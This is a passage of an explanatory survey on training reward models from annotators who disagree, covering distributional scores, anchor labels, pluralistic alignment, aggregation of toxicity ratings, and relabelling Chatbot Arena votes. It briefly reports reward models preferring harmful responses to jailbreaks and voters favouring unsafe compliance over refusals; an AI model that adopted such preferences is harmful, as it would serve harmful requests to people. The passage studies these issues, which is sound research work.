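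Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to each of the others. It is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points on average, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would favour the people with the most extreme preferences.

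Asking each person the same question repeatedly can recover some of this information. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds for each person, so someone who barely cares will often change their answer and someone who cares a lot rarely will. Halving the gap in average benefit between two options roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed per person with a simple averaging method, but adds only a fixed number with their better methods. They prove that no method can improve on that rate.

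The assumption is strong because it treats consistency as a measure of how much someone cares. A rich student might skip the grant information every time but barely mind it.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and

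$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A response that half the annotators love and half hate can get a middling mean and a large spread. A dull response that everyone finds tolerable can get the same mean with a small spread.

The spread in scores can reveal that a dataset contains a conflict. The team calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores explained by the text of the responses. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for the two together. A developer can infer from a drop like this that pooling has hidden something important, but not what caused it, since random noise, different instructions and different values can all increase the spread.

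A developer can also use the spread to avoid contested responses, by ranking each response on a pessimistic score near the bottom of its range. With a second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed list of scores, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful responses to jailbreaks from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Without the pessimistic ranking, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary pooled model, so the benefit came from penalising disagreement. Penalising disagreement is reasonable when the objection is that a response is dangerous, but it would also count against a religious reply to a grieving user if secular annotators disliked it.

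### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread. Suppose two responses have means of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first wins with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or 76%. If we multiply the means and standard deviations by ten, the probability is still 76%, but each variance is 100 times as large.

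A developer therefore can't train one such model on each of two datasets and conclude that the annotators with the larger variance disagree more. Ratios such as $r^2$ avoid this problem because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. These *anchor labels* put the scores on a fixed scale, much as anchor items do when researchers compare two groups. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Half of a bell curve lies above its mean, so the mean is 2. About 84% of the curve lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so that point is 0 and the standard deviation is also 2.

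The method improved reward models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. But the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the resulting scale reflects those models' judgments. Human ratings of "acceptable" and "good" would be a better basis for comparing groups of people.

### Three explanations for an even split

Even a correctly measured variance doesn't show whether people lastingly disagree or just waver. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and the interface forces everyone to pick something. If anonymous annotators split 50–50 and each makes a single forced choice, all three explanations fit the data equally well, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

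Developers can solve this by repeating questions, as described earlier, and adding a "no preference" button, which shows how many people were choosing an answer only because they had to. They need both changes because each reveals something the other cannot.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. If many people decline to choose, the developer should ask more questions or avoid picking a side. If few decline, the developer should personalise when the disagreement lasts and treat it as noise when it doesn't. In their simulations, the threshold for lasting disagreement is equivalent to people agreeing with their own earlier answers 7.5 percentage points more often than with other people's.

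The rule has worked only on simulated data so far. Real annotators can keep disagreeing because they had different guidelines or interpreted "helpful" differently, and Saravanan and colleagues accept that lasting disagreement need not reflect values. A developer should rule out differences in guidelines and interpretation before personalising.

### Serving people who disagree

For disagreement that does come from values, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to serve the people involved. Each relies on a different diagnosis.

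An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, the model sets out several positions instead of defending one. This approach is suitable only when each position is reasonable. If two groups disagree about a medicine because one is wrong about the safe dose, presenting both views would create a false balance. One way to build such a model is to combine the outputs of several models tuned to different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

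A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective on request. This assumes the developer can tell which perspective applies. It works for different instructions as well as different values, because "judge this by safety alone" is also a perspective. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can turn people into stereotypes. This risk is serious because demographics predict individual labels poorly, so it is safer to rely on what users say they want.

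A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for advice, since each user would get an answer drawn at random. Building such a model also requires the most careful diagnosis, because the mix of annotators and the stability of their labels both affect the proportions. Suppose 90% of a population prefers one answer, and random errors flip 20% of the labels. The recorded share is then $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$. A model that matched these labels would give the minority's answer 26% of the time instead of 10%.

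*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalisation as steering a model towards one user's own perspective. This assumes that the user's preferences are stable and that the developer has enough of the user's choices to learn them. Movva and colleagues tried a limited version on Community Alignment, adjusting only for each person's preference for paragraphs or lists. After 16 conversations per person, this improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1% in AUC. The gain is small, but they limited the adjustment deliberately, so that users could have the format they like without being steered towards replies that match their politics.

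Users can also correct what a model infers about them. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw the model's inferences in plain language and could edit or remove them. Their edits improved predictions of later choices. This could help with the unrequested sustainability advice in Community Alignment. If a model inferred from a rejected thrift-shop tip that a user dislikes environmental advice, the user could delete that inference.

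### Five ways to handle disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how to combine conflicting ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. Each response had about three raters on average, and the raters gave different scores in roughly 85% of cases. The team then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

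| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers shouldn't treat it as noise.

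The result fits that conclusion, but it also fits a simpler one, that the methods differ in how much noise they remove and how much information they discard. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, although an average doesn't show who disagreed or by how much. Averaging three ratings is also a standard way to reduce noise. Majority voting may have done worse because it discards the difference between a mild and a strong rating. Keeping only unanimous cases leaves about 15% of the responses, so that method may have done poorly because it had too little data.

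GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity, and lower scores counted as better. The experiment therefore shows which treatment makes a model less toxic by that standard, but it doesn't show which one serves people who disagree.

Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. But people of the same gender often disagreed too, so a separate model for each gender would still average over a lot of disagreement.

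### When several answers are acceptable

Sometimes both groups would accept the same answer, so nobody needs to choose between the groups. Suppose everyone finds responses $A$ and $B$ acceptable, but 80% of one group and 30% of the other slightly prefer $A$. A forced choice would show a 50-point gap. If the annotators had instead judged separately whether each response was acceptable, there would have been no gap.

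*Hidden Consensus* makes this argument. In this Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues let participants accept any number of the three responses to a prompt, and participants accepted more than one 70% of the time. One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. A reader could accept either "1957", which is right for the Federation of Malaya, or "1963", which is right for the formation of Malaysia. A dataset with one winner per prompt would treat the other answer as a loser, and a preference model trained on it would learn to score that answer lower.

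They also report that picking one winner per prompt makes support look more lopsided than it is. The first response won 57 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14, although majorities accepted them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because at least two responses tied for the most support on 44 of the 107 prompts, and the tie-breaking rule could account for much of the first response's lead. The study is too small to show how common hidden agreement is elsewhere, but the argument about forced choices doesn't depend on its numbers.

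Preference models also do worse on questions with several good answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. The team then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and trained the reward model to give the winner a bigger lead when the votes were unanimous than when they were split. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63. Because the votes were simulated, this method can lower a model's confidence without more human votes, but it doesn't measure what people accept.

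### Overriding the annotators

A developer may understand what annotators want and still decide not to train a model to follow those preferences. Movva and colleagues made this choice with Chatbot Arena, whose voters often choose an unsafe answer over a refusal. They trained a reward model on the original votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it had to pick the best of four responses. It was right 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in the comparisons where the contrast between refusing and complying was strongest. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other subjects did not measurably change.

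Movva and colleagues call many of the original votes "misaligned", and there is a good case for overriding them. The people a harmful answer could hurt had no vote. Someone testing a chatbot's limits on a website may enjoy seeing it comply without thinking a public product should. A company that releases a chatbot is also responsible for what it does, whatever the voters preferred.

The experiment doesn't show that the votes were mistakes, though the word "misaligned" suggests they were. A score so far below chance points to a consistent preference rather than carelessness. The improvement is also partly circular, because the team changed the labels to favour refusals of harmful requests and then used a test that rewards safe responses to such requests. The higher score shows that the relabelling worked as intended, but the new labels are almost certainly further from what the voters wanted.

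Whether to swap the labels is therefore a policy decision, even when developers know the cause of the disagreement. The decision is easy for instructions on building a weapon. But the swapped comparisons also involved sexual requests, and Arena's voters also disliked it when models avoided sexual roleplay. An adult who asks for a sexual story may harm nobody, so a developer who refuses is applying its own standard of what a chatbot should be for, and other reasonable companies could choose differently.

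The same swaps also change chatbot rankings. Arena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. When the team recalculated the ratings with swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new ranking would mislead a reader who wants to know what users like, though it may be a better guide to which model to deploy. A developer who overrides votes should keep the originals, publish the rule for changing them, and describe the result as the company's policy.
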